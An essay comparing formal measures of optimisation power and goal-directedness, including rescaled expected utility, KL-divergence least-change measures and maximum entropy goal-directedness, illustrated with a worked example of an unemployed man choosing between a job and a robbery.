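The commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who suggested dividing by the standard deviation wanted to make power linear in utility instead of measuring it in bits. They recommended dividing by the standard deviation for weak optimisers. For strong optimisers, which we expect to get close to the maximum, we could divide by the difference between the best utility and the default expected utility, so that the best outcome scores 1.

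| What we divide by | Its size for the man | Power of the job | Power of the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation under the default | 9.95 | About 1.0 | 0 |
| Distance to the best outcome | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The differences are larger when we compare situations. Suppose the robot from the earlier example guarantees that a room will be tidy, and we vary the chance that the room would have been tidy anyway.

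| Default chance of a tidy room | Range | Standard deviation | Distance to the best | Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1 | 2 bits |
| 1/2,048 | 0.9995 | 45.2 | 1 | 11 bits |

When expected utility is rescaled by the standard deviation, the score grows without limit as a tidy room becomes less likely by default. Rescaled expected utility can therefore reflect improbability, but only in comparisons between situations. This supports the researchers' caution about calling their result an impossibility proof.

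Dividing by the distance to the best outcome gives the robot a score of 1 every time, because it always achieves all the possible improvement. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* presents this scale as appealing when the default is a random policy, since each utility function then has an equal chance to move the outcome away from random and towards outcomes it ranks higher, but notes that "random policy" isn't well defined. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the distance is how much utility an agent would give up to learn its own utility function if it would otherwise act at random.

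That post compares several scales and finds that only the range passes all four of its tests. One test is that reversing someone's preferences should reverse the sign of their scores. Suppose the room had a 1/4 chance of being tidy, and a visitor likes untidy rooms as much as the owner likes tidy ones. Dividing by the range gives the robot a score of 0.75 for the owner and −0.75 for the visitor. Dividing by the distance to the best outcome gives it 1 for the owner and −3 for the visitor.

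The standard deviation passes that test but fails another, because it changes when we duplicate one of the agent's strategies. This matters less for optimisation power, since splitting the wage into fifty equally good jobs also splits its default probability and leaves the standard deviation the same.

The additive rule for sequences of actions gives a stronger reason to prefer the range. Suppose the man starts with certain poverty, moves to a fair coin toss between the wage and no income, and then gets the wage for certain. With the range, the steps score 0.5 each and the whole change scores 1. With the distance to the best outcome, the steps score 0.5 and 1, but the whole change scores 1. With the standard deviation, the first step's score is infinite, because there was no uncertainty at the start.

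In general, write k₁ and k₂ for the scales at the start of the first and second steps, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the successive expected utilities. The rule requires

k₁(E₃ − E₁) = k₁(E₂ − E₁) + k₂(E₃ − E₂),

which simplifies to k₁ = k₂ unless the second step leaves expected utility unchanged. The scale therefore can't depend on the default distribution, which excludes the standard deviation and with it any sensitivity to improbability.

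A weakness of the range is that impossible outcomes affect it. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 leaves the other two scales unchanged, but it increases the man's range from 20 to 1,020 and so reduces the job's power from 0.5 to about 0.01.

The same kind of problem discouraged the researchers from using their utility-weighted version of Yudkowsky's measure, which uses shares of default expected utility instead of default probabilities. This version gives the robbery zero bits and the job only about 0.01, but adding the impossible outcome raises these values to 0.97 and 1.00 bits.

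This version meets the averaging condition but not the zero condition. The post's counterexample has utilities of 0, 4 and 8, default probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and achieved probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Expected utility is 3 under both distributions, but the action has a power of about 0.07 bits.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* thought that removing an impossible outcome from a model shouldn't have much effect. Otherwise, someone could rig a comparison between two moral theories by including impossible outcomes that matter under only one of them. The commenter also saw a counterargument, which is that we may have to settle on a scale before we know which outcomes are impossible.

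No measure can meet the first six desiderata, add up over sequences and ignore impossible outcomes entirely, even if we exclude indifferent agents. Suppose no income has utility 0, the takings 10 and the wage 20, and we raise the wage to 40. For a step from no income to the takings, the wage is impossible both before and after, so k must stay the same. If we then raise the takings to 20, they are impossible for a step from no income to the wage, so k again stays the same. We have now doubled every utility without changing k, but scale invariance requires k to halve. This is a proper impossibility result, though it uses a rule for sequences that the researchers only suggested and a stricter ban on weirdness than theirs.

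### Measuring power by description length

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, found a way to express expected utility in bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he proposes that optimising a system means making its state shorter to describe in a particular code. Morse code has a short signal for "e" and a long one for "q" because "e" is more common. Similarly, we can choose a code that gives short descriptions to worlds with a finished house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the description of the world.

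An efficient code uses −log₂ r bits to describe an outcome of probability r. To turn the man's utilities into a code, we invent a model in which better outcomes are more probable, for example one where the probability doubles with every 10 units of utility.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the model | Description length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| Robbery takings | 10 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
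| Wage | 20 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

The average description takes 1.81 bits by default. The job shortens it by 1 bit, and the robbery doesn't shorten it. In general, if the model's probabilities are proportional to 2^(k × u(x)), an action shortens the average description by k × (E_a(u) − E_p(u)) bits, which is the formula from Proposition 1.

Wentworth points out that the average description length is the sum of the outcome's unpredictability and the KL divergence of its distribution from the model. The robbery makes the outcome completely predictable, which reduces the first part by 1.07 bits, but it also increases the divergence by 1.07 bits. These changes cancel, so the robbery scores zero even though it changes so much.

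The bits don't provide a natural unit, though. Wentworth notes that every utility function has a family of models, one for each positive k. If we doubled the probability for each unit of utility instead, the job would save 10 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take k to be 1 and conclude that the extra bits are just extra units of utility, so rescaling the utilities rescales the power.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems might have a meaningful utility scale, because they probably choose better options more often without always choosing the best. One of the researchers asked where the scale would come from. We could perhaps estimate it from how often an agent makes each choice, but it would then reflect how consistently the agent chooses. Two people with the same preferences and prospects who took the same job would get different scores if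 one was usually more careless.

### Is rescaled expected utility a failure?

Keeping both the zero condition and averaging leaves rescaled expected utility. This falls short of the post's own standard, because a measure was supposed to do more than restate expected utility. The researchers wanted something like information rather than odds, which are only another way of writing probabilities. Rescaled expected utility is much more like odds.

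But the post ends with the question of whether utility functions are already the "true name" of optimisation, the definition that properly captures the concept. Shannon had something to discover because probabilities don't directly measure information, whereas utilities already measure how well an agent has got what it wants. One commenter mostly agreed, but held that there is a separate concept of optimisation unrelated to utility functions.

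In 2012, a commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* gave Altair similar advice, telling him to keep things simple and use the rate of change of expected utility. Altair had wanted constant power to produce exponential growth in utility, but the commenter thought utility should grow exponentially only if power does.

An example from the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* also favours expected utility. Suppose every solution to a problem has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The post argues that we needn't fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Someone replied that counting bits is useful here because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. That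 seems right, but we have to compare the bits with the utilities to see it.

The change in expected utility is a sensible, if unsurprising, measure for comparing one agent's actions in one situation. The zero condition and strict monotonicity both refer to expected utility, and the averaging condition rules out using a nonlinear function of it. Anyone dissatisfied with this result would therefore need to question one of these conditions rather than look for a better scale.

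The result is more disappointing for comparisons between agents. Shannon's conditions also leave the unit of information open, but once we choose bits, we can use them for every probability distribution. With optimisation power, we have to set the scale again for each utility function, so we still lack the common unit that made the analogy with information attractive.

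## Can a measure reward difficulty and still give zero when nothing is gained?

For one person in one situation, rescaled expected utility does not reflect how hard an improvement was to get. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore gave up the averaging condition and turned to an idea from Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations. His least-change measure is how far the default distribution would have to move to do at least as well as the action did.

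### KL divergence

This requires a number for how far apart two distributions are. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence, named after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

D(p‖q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

Suppose outcomes follow p, but someone believes they follow q. D(p‖q) is how much more surprisal, in bits, this person has on average than someone who believes p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same.

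The order of p and q in D(p‖q) matters. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads. D(p‖q) is infinite, because the fair coin sometimes lands tails, which is impossible under q. D(q‖p) is only 1 bit, because someone who thinks the coin is fair is surprised by 1 bit each time it lands heads.

### The least change that does as well

Garrabrant's measure is

power of action a = the smallest D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with E_p′(u) ≥ E_a(u).

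The post calls the divergence a "disturbance", meaning an effect on the world regardless of anyone's goals. An action may disturb the world much more than it needed to, but the extra disturbance gets no credit.

The robbery leaves the man's expected utility at 10. The default distribution already achieves this without any change, so the robbery scores zero. So does every other action that leaves expected utility unchanged, which means the measure meets the zero condition.

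Now suppose the man looks for a job in a way that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves him with no income. His expected utility is 18. To find the nearest distribution that does as well, we can use a formula from *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023), a paper on finding the best of several options by sampling them. We divide each default probability by 1 + λ(18 − u(x)) and choose λ, here about 0.224, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

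| Outcome | Default probability | Divide by | Nearest distribution | The job search itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income | 0.495 | 5.04 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| Robbery takings | 0.01 | 2.80 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Wage | 0.495 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.9 |

The power of the job search is then

0.495 × log₂ 5.04 + 0.01 × log₂ 2.80 + 0.495 × log₂ 0.551 ≈ 0.74 bits.

The divergence between the default and the job search itself is infinite, because the search rules out the takings, which had a small chance by default. But the nearest distribution with the same expected utility keeps a small chance of a robbery, so the search gets only 0.74 bits.

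This also limits how far the measure rewards difficulty. If we raise the utility of the takings to 15, the robbery increases expected utility from 10.05 to 15 but scores only 0.21 bits. The nearest distribution that does as well leaves the chance of the takings at 0.01 and moves probability from no income to the wage. Making the takings rarer by default would hardly change the score. So the measure rewards the difficulty of reaching a given expected utility, not the difficulty of the man's chosen method. Someone who thinks the robbery deserves credit for its rarity will still be dissatisfied.

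The post allows for other notions of disturbance, so we could instead measure how much probability has to move between outcomes. The job search would then score 0.4 and a certain job 0.505, almost the same as the change in expected utility divided by the range (0.4 and 0.5). The smallest change that achieves a given improvement moves probability from the worst outcome to the best, and each unit of probability moved raises expected utility by the same amount. KL divergence, rather than the idea of least change, therefore makes the measure sensitive to improbability.

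### Guarantees

The certain job has an expected utility of 20, and only a distribution that guarantees the wage has an expected utility that high. The man had a 0.505 chance of ending up with something else by default, so D(p‖p′) is infinite, as it was for the fair coin and the coin that always lands heads.

We can avoid this by reversing the order and minimising D(p′‖p) instead. For the certain job, this gives log₂(1/0.495) ≈ 1.01 bits. The two versions differ more and more as the job search becomes more reliable:

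| Chance that the search succeeds | Expected utility | Original version, D(p‖p′) | Reverse version, D(p′‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 2.35 | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 20 | Infinite | 1.01 |

In the original version, each tenfold reduction in the chance of failure adds about 1.7 bits, even when it makes almost no difference to expected utility. The score of a reliable action therefore depends mostly on a tiny chance of failure that nobody can estimate well. This problem remains even if nothing is ever completely certain and infinite scores never arise in practice.

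The original version behaves this way because D(p‖p′) is the average evidence that each observation provides against p′ when p is true. The score therefore measures how quickly someone watching the default outcomes could rule out that the default is as good as the action. *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) studies the same minimisation, because a confidence interval has to rule out wrong values of an average. A single month without income rules out a guaranteed wage, so the score is infinite. This is a sensible measure of how easily we can tell two situations apart, but it doesn't seem to be what we mean by steering the world.

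### The reverse version and luck

The reverse version has a simpler solution. We multiply each default probability by 2^(k × u(x)), rescale the results to add up to 1, and choose k to get the required expected utility. With powers of e instead of 2, this is what Cross and colleagues call a Boltzmann optimizer. As k grows, the probability concentrates on the best outcomes.

They use k itself as the optimizing power, whereas the reverse version measures how far the distribution has moved. Doubling all the man's utilities halves the k needed for the job search but leaves the score at 0.54 bits, so only the score meets the scale invariance condition.

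If an action guarantees the best outcome, its score in the reverse version is minus the logarithm of that outcome's default probability. This is the same as its score on Yudkowsky's measure, so the room-tidying robot again gets 11 bits. But the robbery still gets zero when the takings are worth 10, so the reverse version does, with some qualification, both reward difficulty and give zero when nothing is gained.

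We could also interpret the certain job's 1.01 bits in terms of luck. If the man leaves his income to chance every month, with the same default probabilities and independent months, his chance of a wage in all n months is 0.495ⁿ, or about 2^(−1.01n), so each month adds about 1.01 bits to the luck he would need to match the certain job.

For the 90% job search, we need the chance that his average utility over n months is at least 18. A theorem proved by the mathematician Ivan Sanov gives the rate at which this chance falls. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (2025) explains that over many trials, the observed frequencies of outcomes are exponentially unlikely to differ much from the true probabilities, with KL divergence as the rate. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) states the theorem for a whole set of possible frequencies:

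(1/n) × log₂(chance that the frequencies fall in the set) → −(smallest D(p′‖p) in the set).

In our case, the set contains all frequencies with an average utility of at least 18. The smallest divergence is 0.54 bits, so in the long run each further month makes such an average about 1.45 times less likely. The theorem gives only the long-run rate. Applying that rate to ten months gives 2^(−5.4), or about 2.4%, whereas the actual chance is about 1%.

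Yudkowsky's measure also uses the chance of doing at least as well by luck, but for a single draw. In one month, the man has a 0.505 chance of getting at least the robbery's takings, so the robbery scores about one bit. Over many months, his chance of averaging at least 10 stays near one half, because 10 is his average anyway. The rate is therefore zero, and so is the robbery's score under the measure that uses the rate.

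The weakness of this interpretation is that the man may choose only once. There is then nothing to average, and someone who cares how difficult that one robbery was may see no reason to imagine it repeated. But expected utility is also an average, so this objection applies to using expected utility as much as to the reverse version.

### What happens without averaging

Suppose the man tosses a fair coin to decide between the robbery and the certain job. The averaging condition requires a score halfway between 0 and 1.01, which is about 0.51 bits. The reverse version gives 0.19 bits. Its score is lower because, although his expected utility is halfway between 10 and 20, the second half of the improvement is harder to get by luck than the first.

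*Optimisation Measures* suggests replacing the averaging condition with convexity, which would require only that a random choice between two actions never score higher than the average of their scores. Both versions of Garrabrant's measure are convex for actions that raise expected utility. The post adds that power might then be an "infra-expectation", a kind of expectation that uses a set of possible averages rather than one. For the reverse version, we can write this out as

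power of action a = the largest value, over all k ≥ 0, of k × E_a(u) − log₂(E_p(2^(k × u))).

For each fixed k, this is the average of the outcomes' scores, where outcome x scores k × u(x) minus a constant. We can therefore still score the outcomes, but the scores depend on the action because the best k does. A measure that meets the averaging condition has to use the same scores for every action.

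On either version, the scores of successive actions need not add up to the score of the overall change. Suppose one action raises the chance of a tidy room from 1/4 to 1/2, and a second raises it from 1/2 to 3/4. Both versions give the two steps a total of about 0.40 bits, but give the overall change 0.79 bits.

### Outcomes that are impossible by default

In the original version, an outcome that never happens by default has p(x) = 0, so it contributes nothing to D(p‖p′), however much probability p′ gives it. Giving it probability increases the divergence only by taking that probability from other outcomes.

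Suppose we add an outcome in which the man gets a fortune from an imaginary uncle. It has a utility of 1,000 and no chance of happening, whatever he does. Moving about 0.8% of the probability to this outcome is enough to match the job search. *Best arm identification in rare events* notes the same possibility in its solution, where the nearest distribution can give some probability to the highest allowed value even if the original distribution gave it none.

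In the reverse version, p′ can't give probability to an outcome that was impossible by default, because the divergence would be infinite. The uncle's fortune therefore makes no difference. But if the man has no chance of a wage by default, any action that does better than his best default outcome scores infinity. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) proves the corresponding result for low averages. At the lowest possible value, the answer is minus the logarithm of that value's probability, and below that value it is infinite.

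In the last row of the table, the default probabilities are 0.9 for no income, 0.1 for the takings and 0 for the wage.

| Situation | Original: 90% search | Original: certain job | Reverse: 90% search | Reverse: certain job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.74 | Infinite | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| With the uncle's impossible fortune | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| With no default chance of a wage | 3.22 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

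The second row is a serious problem for the original version. The post calls the measure "not obviously weird", but rejects an earlier attempt because an impossible outcome with very low utility could change the score. Garrabrant's measure has the same fault when the impossible outcome has very high utility. The imaginary fortune lowers the certain job's score from infinity to 0.015 bits, and a better one would bring it as close to zero as we like.

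The reverse version's infinite scores are easier to accept, since luck could never produce these results. But they conflict with strict monotonicity, because the search and the certain job get the same infinite score even though the job is better. We can avoid this by giving every outcome at least a small default probability, though the scores will then depend on how small it is.

The reverse version also isn't continuous in the utilities. As the utility of the takings rises towards 20, the certain job keeps its score of 1.01 bits, but the score drops to 0.99 when the utility reaches 20. Yudkowsky's measure has the same jump.

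### Losses

Garrabrant's own measure gives zero to every loss, because the default already does better. The half that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added for losses is

power of a harmful action a = −(the smallest D(p_a‖p′) among all p′ with E_p′(u) ≥ E_p(u)).

This is the least disturbance needed to get from the action's result back to something as good as the default. *Optimisation Measures* claims in Proposition 2 that the combined measure meets all the formal desiderata except averaging, but an example with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 2 shows that it also fails strict monotonicity.

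| Action | Probabilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.39, 0.20, 0.41 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 0, 1, 0 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| Gamble | 0.56, 0, 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.01 |

Repairing the certain middle outcome requires giving the best outcome a 1/11 chance, which brings expected utility back to 1. The middle outcome's probability falls to 10/11, and the divergence is log₂(11/10) ≈ 0.14 bits. Repairing the gamble only requires changing its odds from 0.56 and 0.44 to an even chance of each, for a divergence of about 0.01 bits. The gamble has lower expected utility but higher power, so strict monotonicity fails.

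The proof covers actions that do better than the default and treats the case of two losses as similar. But we score every gain starting from the default distribution, so a higher target can only require a larger change. When we score losses, we start from a different distribution for each action, so a bad result can be closer to a good one than a less bad result is.

Continuity also fails, but only in extreme cases. Suppose a room has a one in a million chance of being untidy, and a robot makes sure that it is tidy. In the original version the robot scores infinity, and still does if the chance is one in a billion, but it scores zero if the room was certain to be tidy anyway. The proof assumes that KL divergence is continuous, which isn't true where probabilities reach zero.

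A footnote in the post contains a better way to score losses. It is meant for deliberate harm rather than accidental damage, and it uses the least disturbance needed to do even worse. The printed formula allows any p′ that is no better than the default, so the answer would always be zero. To match the footnote's wording, it should be

power of a harmful action a = −(the smallest D(p‖p′) among all p′ with E_p′(u) ≤ E_a(u)).

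We now start from the default for losses too, and a lower expected utility requires a larger change. In the example, the certain middle outcome gets −0.009 bits and the gamble gets −0.013, which is the right order. *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* also defines its upward and downward minimisations from a single starting distribution.

With the correction, guaranteed losses get infinite scores, just as guaranteed gains do. A man who makes sure he has no income scores −1 bit under the post's main formula, because an even chance of the wage would make up for the loss. Under the footnote's formula, he scores minus infinity. If we use the reverse divergence for both halves, he scores −1.01 bits and the certain job scores 1.01. As long as every outcome has a nonzero default probability, this version meets the zero condition and strict monotonicity without infinite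 scores.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese, is closely related to the reverse version.

Entropy, or average surprisal, is highest when every option is equally likely. For each expected utility the agent could achieve, we find the highest-entropy way of choosing that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from perfect pursuit of the goal through pure chance to perfect avoidance. We then take the prediction that best fits the agent's behaviour and calculate how much better it fits than a prediction that every option is equally likely.

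For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits.

For one decision with a known utility function, this is the same quantity as the reverse version with random choice as the default. If there are N options and r gives each of them the same probability, then

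D(π′‖r) = log₂ N − entropy of π′,

where π′ is any way of choosing. The most random way of achieving a given expected utility is therefore also the nearest to random choice. The best prediction has the form we found for the reverse version, with each option's probability proportional to 2^(k × its expected utility). Its average accuracy depends only on the agent's expected utility and not on which options produced it. The score is therefore the smallest D(π′‖r) among all ways of choosing with the agent's expected utility.

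We have to compare ways of choosing rather than all distributions of outcomes. The mouse can change where it goes but not where the cheese is, so we keep the probabilities of the cheese's position fixed.

The measure therefore meets the zero condition for a single decision. If an agent's expected utility is the same as it would be with random choice, the best prediction is random choice and the score is zero, even if the agent is completely predictable, like the mouse that always goes left.

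The measure fails strict monotonicity, because it gives positive scores to agents that do worse than random. Suppose the unemployed man can commit the robbery, do nothing or take the job, with expected utilities of 10, 10 and 20. Choosing at random gives him 13.3. The job scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but the robbery and doing nothing each score 0.58 bits for being reliably worse than random. With the paper's optional minus sign, both of these scores become −0.58, and the measure also meets strict monotonicity for a single decision.

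Calculating a separate prediction for each expected utility also makes the measure independent of the scale of utility. With a fixed k, doubling the utility of cheese would make the same mouse seem more goal-directed.

The measure does reward difficulty in a sense. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a small simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal agent's score at each size. The score fell as the goal became easier to reach, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

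The score still depends on how we describe the choices. If we list fifty equally good jobs instead of one, choosing at random does much better, so getting a job scores much lower. The paper also warns that an agent can look highly goal-directed towards its own actions, since some utility function will always favour exactly what it did. A low score means only that we lack evidence that the agent pursues the goals we thought to test.

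### Later measures of goal-directedness

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes the dependence on description further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, two mice watch each other while they look for cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second must decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The standard model has a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically, and adding a second mouse can make the calculation intractable. This is a good argument against treating the score as a property of the mouse alone, but it doesn't show that the score is useless once we have stated the utility function, the options and the default.

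Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures confuse having a goal with being able to achieve it. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's capabilities − random performance).

An agent that does only as well as random choice scores 0, one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does worse than random scores below 0. The measure therefore meets the zero condition with random choice as the default. For a fixed task and fixed capabilities, it is again a rescaled expected utility, so it still averages over outcomes. It adjusts for ability instead of giving extra credit for improbable results.

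In one test by Everitt and colleagues, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements to find the tallest blocks. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when this was its only task. They then used these errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1), often because they took too few measurements. A model that can't measure well could still score 1 by doing its best.

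Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves. In some grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If both paths lead to the goal equally reliably, a measure that meets the zero condition gives no credit for preferring the one with the key. We still learn something about the model from this preference, which is a reason to look at more than its power to reach the goal.

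## What is the number supposed to tell us?

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what use the proposed measure had. People have wanted such a number to rank results, detect optimisers, judge an agent's capabilities, and track how much training has changed a language model. The zero condition comes from a different aim, which is to measure how much an action has improved things by someone's own preferences, so it may not suit all of these uses.

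### Position in an ordering

Altair's later view is that optimisation requires only an ordering of states from worse to better. He imagines space probes that land on an unfamiliar planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. We can order the probes' positions by depth and calculate how improbable it was that they would end up so low, even though the crater has no wishes and never chooses between gambles. Altair thinks utility functions are for agents that do make such choices. The research group Dovetail takes a similar view on its wiki page *Optimization*, which has the same title as Yudkowsky's post. Dovetail measures every optimising system by how far it moves up the ordering, but lists expected utility only for systems where we can attribute the optimisation to a particular part.

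The zero condition refers to expected utility, so we can't even state it on this view, but there is a simpler counterpart. Altair scores a change from state x to state y as

log₂(default probability of a state at least as good as x / default probability of a state at least as good as y),

which is zero when x and y tie. If both states are certain, equal expected utility just means that they tie, so this rule agrees with the zero condition. The difference comes with gambles. The robbery gains nothing because the man values the takings exactly as much as his default mixture of no income, takings and wage, and we can't learn that from an ordering of the three outcomes.

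Armstrong's 2012 example shows how much information an ordering leaves out. There are eight equally likely outcomes, with utilities from 0 to 7. The second-best outcome scores 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. An even gamble between the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) also averages 2 bits. Armstrong then raised the utility of the best outcome to ten trillion, and after that raised the second best to ten trillion minus one.

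| Utilities of the second-best and best outcomes | Expected utility of doing nothing | Second best for certain | Gamble | Score of either in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 6 and ten trillion | 1.25 trillion | 6 | 5 trillion | 2 |
| Ten trillion minus one and ten trillion | 2.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 |

The gamble goes from slightly worse than the second-best outcome to vastly better to much worse, but the scores stay the same. In the middle row, the second-best outcome is far worse even than doing nothing, which gives a one in eight chance of ten trillion.

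Armstrong concluded that we can't score a gamble by averaging the scores of its outcomes. A reader suggested scoring it by the share of all possible gambles with at least as high an expected utility. Under this method, a guaranteed best outcome scores infinity, which the reader accepted because nothing in the real world is certain. But the method requires utilities and, like Yudkowsky's count of plans, it scores the robbery no higher than doing nothing.

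*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises a similar difficulty about comparing agents. In a version of its example, one agent has a 0.5 chance of the best state and a 0.5 chance of the third best, while another has a 0.9 chance of the second best and a 0.1 chance of the fourth best. We can't tell from the ordering alone which agent does better, because the first does if only the best state is worth much, and the second does if the two best states are almost equally good and the others are terrible.

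The post considers converting the ordering into bits with Yudkowsky's formula and averaging them, but points out that the bits would then be a reward we were maximising. For the unemployed man, the rewards would be 0 for no income, 0.99 for the takings and 1.01 for the wage. These would be sensible utilities for someone who dreads having no income and hardly cares where his income comes from, and for him the robbery is a large gain.

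If we subtract the score for doing nothing, Yudkowsky's measure equals the change in this imaginary person's expected utility. It therefore meets the zero condition for his preferences, but not for those of the man we started with. The imaginary person's preferences would also be strange, because the bits depend on the default probabilities and his preferences would have to change whenever those probabilities did.

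An ordering is enough to rank results that have already happened, such as the positions of the probes, and for these the zero condition adds only that tied results get equal scores. To grade an action with an uncertain result, we also need utilities, and asking the agent for them seems better than taking them from the default probabilities.

### Evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky also wanted to use the measure as evidence that something is optimising. A highly optimised outcome is very improbable without an optimiser, so seeing one should make us suspect that there is one. This inference works only if there is no simpler explanation. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we explain nothing more by adding that it is optimising for heads.

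A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Yudkowsky's measure likewise uses the chance of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. But to update our beliefs by Bayes's rule, we need the probability of the actual outcome, both with and without an optimiser.

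In the commenter's example, we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome of 10 bits. An outcome at least that good has a 1 in 1,024 chance without an optimiser, but an optimiser would have done better, so the 10 bits are evidence against an optimiser.

The commenter thought the measure might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. We can check this by supposing that the number lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and that outcomes are finely graded. For an outcome of b bits,

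(probability with an optimiser) / (probability without one) = 2^b / (100 × ln 2).

At 10 bits the ratio is about 15, and each further bit doubles it. At 5 bits it is only 0.46, so a mildly good outcome is evidence against there being an optimiser. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits, which is b − 6.1. Yudkowsky's measure therefore differs from the evidence only by a constant, but this result depends on what we assumed about optimisers.

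The zero condition doesn't help us infer what someone was aiming for. Suppose a detective wonders whether the unemployed man was planning a robbery. By default, the man had a 1% chance of getting the takings, while a determined robber might get them 80% of the time. The robbery is 80 times as likely if he is a determined robber, which is about 6.3 bits of evidence that he is. Now suppose the detective wonders whether the man was trying to maximise his income. Someone with that aim might rob only one time in a thousand, a tenth of the default chance, so the robbery is about 3.3 bits of evidence against it. Neither number is zero, although the robbery leaves the man's expected utility unchanged.

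Sometimes the calculation does give zero, as with MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which also avoids the p-value problem. But that zero depends on the models of behaviour they chose to compare. With a different kind of model, the same behaviour might well be evidence of a goal.

*What is optimization power, formally?* raises a more basic objection. Its writer wanted to estimate the pace of AI development, and thought Yudkowsky had only described how we infer anything at all and applied that to the vague notion of an optimisation process. That seems a little harsh, since the measure does give a number once we have an ordering and a default. But even if we can use that number to detect an optimiser, it may not help us estimate how fast optimisers are improving.

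### What an agent could do

Armstrong pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's measure, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't think this counted against the measure, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is rather than how powerful it could be in other circumstances. One reader disagreed and wanted a measure of the system's potential that would leave out the rest of the environment.

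Scores based on results can change when the agent's abilities don't. In another example from the same discussion, an agent that has to print a whole number, and wants the smallest one possible, prints 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, each equally likely by default, the agent scores about 33 bits. With twenty digits it scores about 66 bits, although printing 0 is no harder. The change in expected utility divided by the range is 0.5 for both printers, so this measure avoids the problem, but it can't be used to predict what the agent would do with a different task.

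One way to measure ability is to look at many goals instead of one. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) does this by averaging the best result an agent could achieve for each possible goal from its current position. It includes a proof that positions with more options have more power in this sense.

Suppose a man can choose between having no income, robbing someone and taking a job, and we pick his goal by giving each outcome a random utility between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so his average attainable utility is 3/4. If he couldn't rob anyone, it would be 2/3. The ability to rob therefore raises this average, even if his actual goal is a high income and robbing would gain him nothing.

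This may be another reason the robbery seems to take power. A successful robber has shown that he can do something most people can't. But the average describes his position, not his action, so the zero condition doesn't apply to it. The average also doesn't help the brilliant peasant, because the king still has more options. And it depends on how we list the options. If we list fifty separate jobs instead of one, the man's average rises from 3/4 to 52/53.

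If we want to know how well he used his options, we could measure regret, as a commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* suggested. Regret is the payoff of the best available strategy minus the payoff of the strategy used. The job has a regret of 0, while the robbery and doing nothing each have a regret of 10. Regret gives equal scores to actions with equal expected utility, but it assigns zero to the best option instead of to doing nothing.

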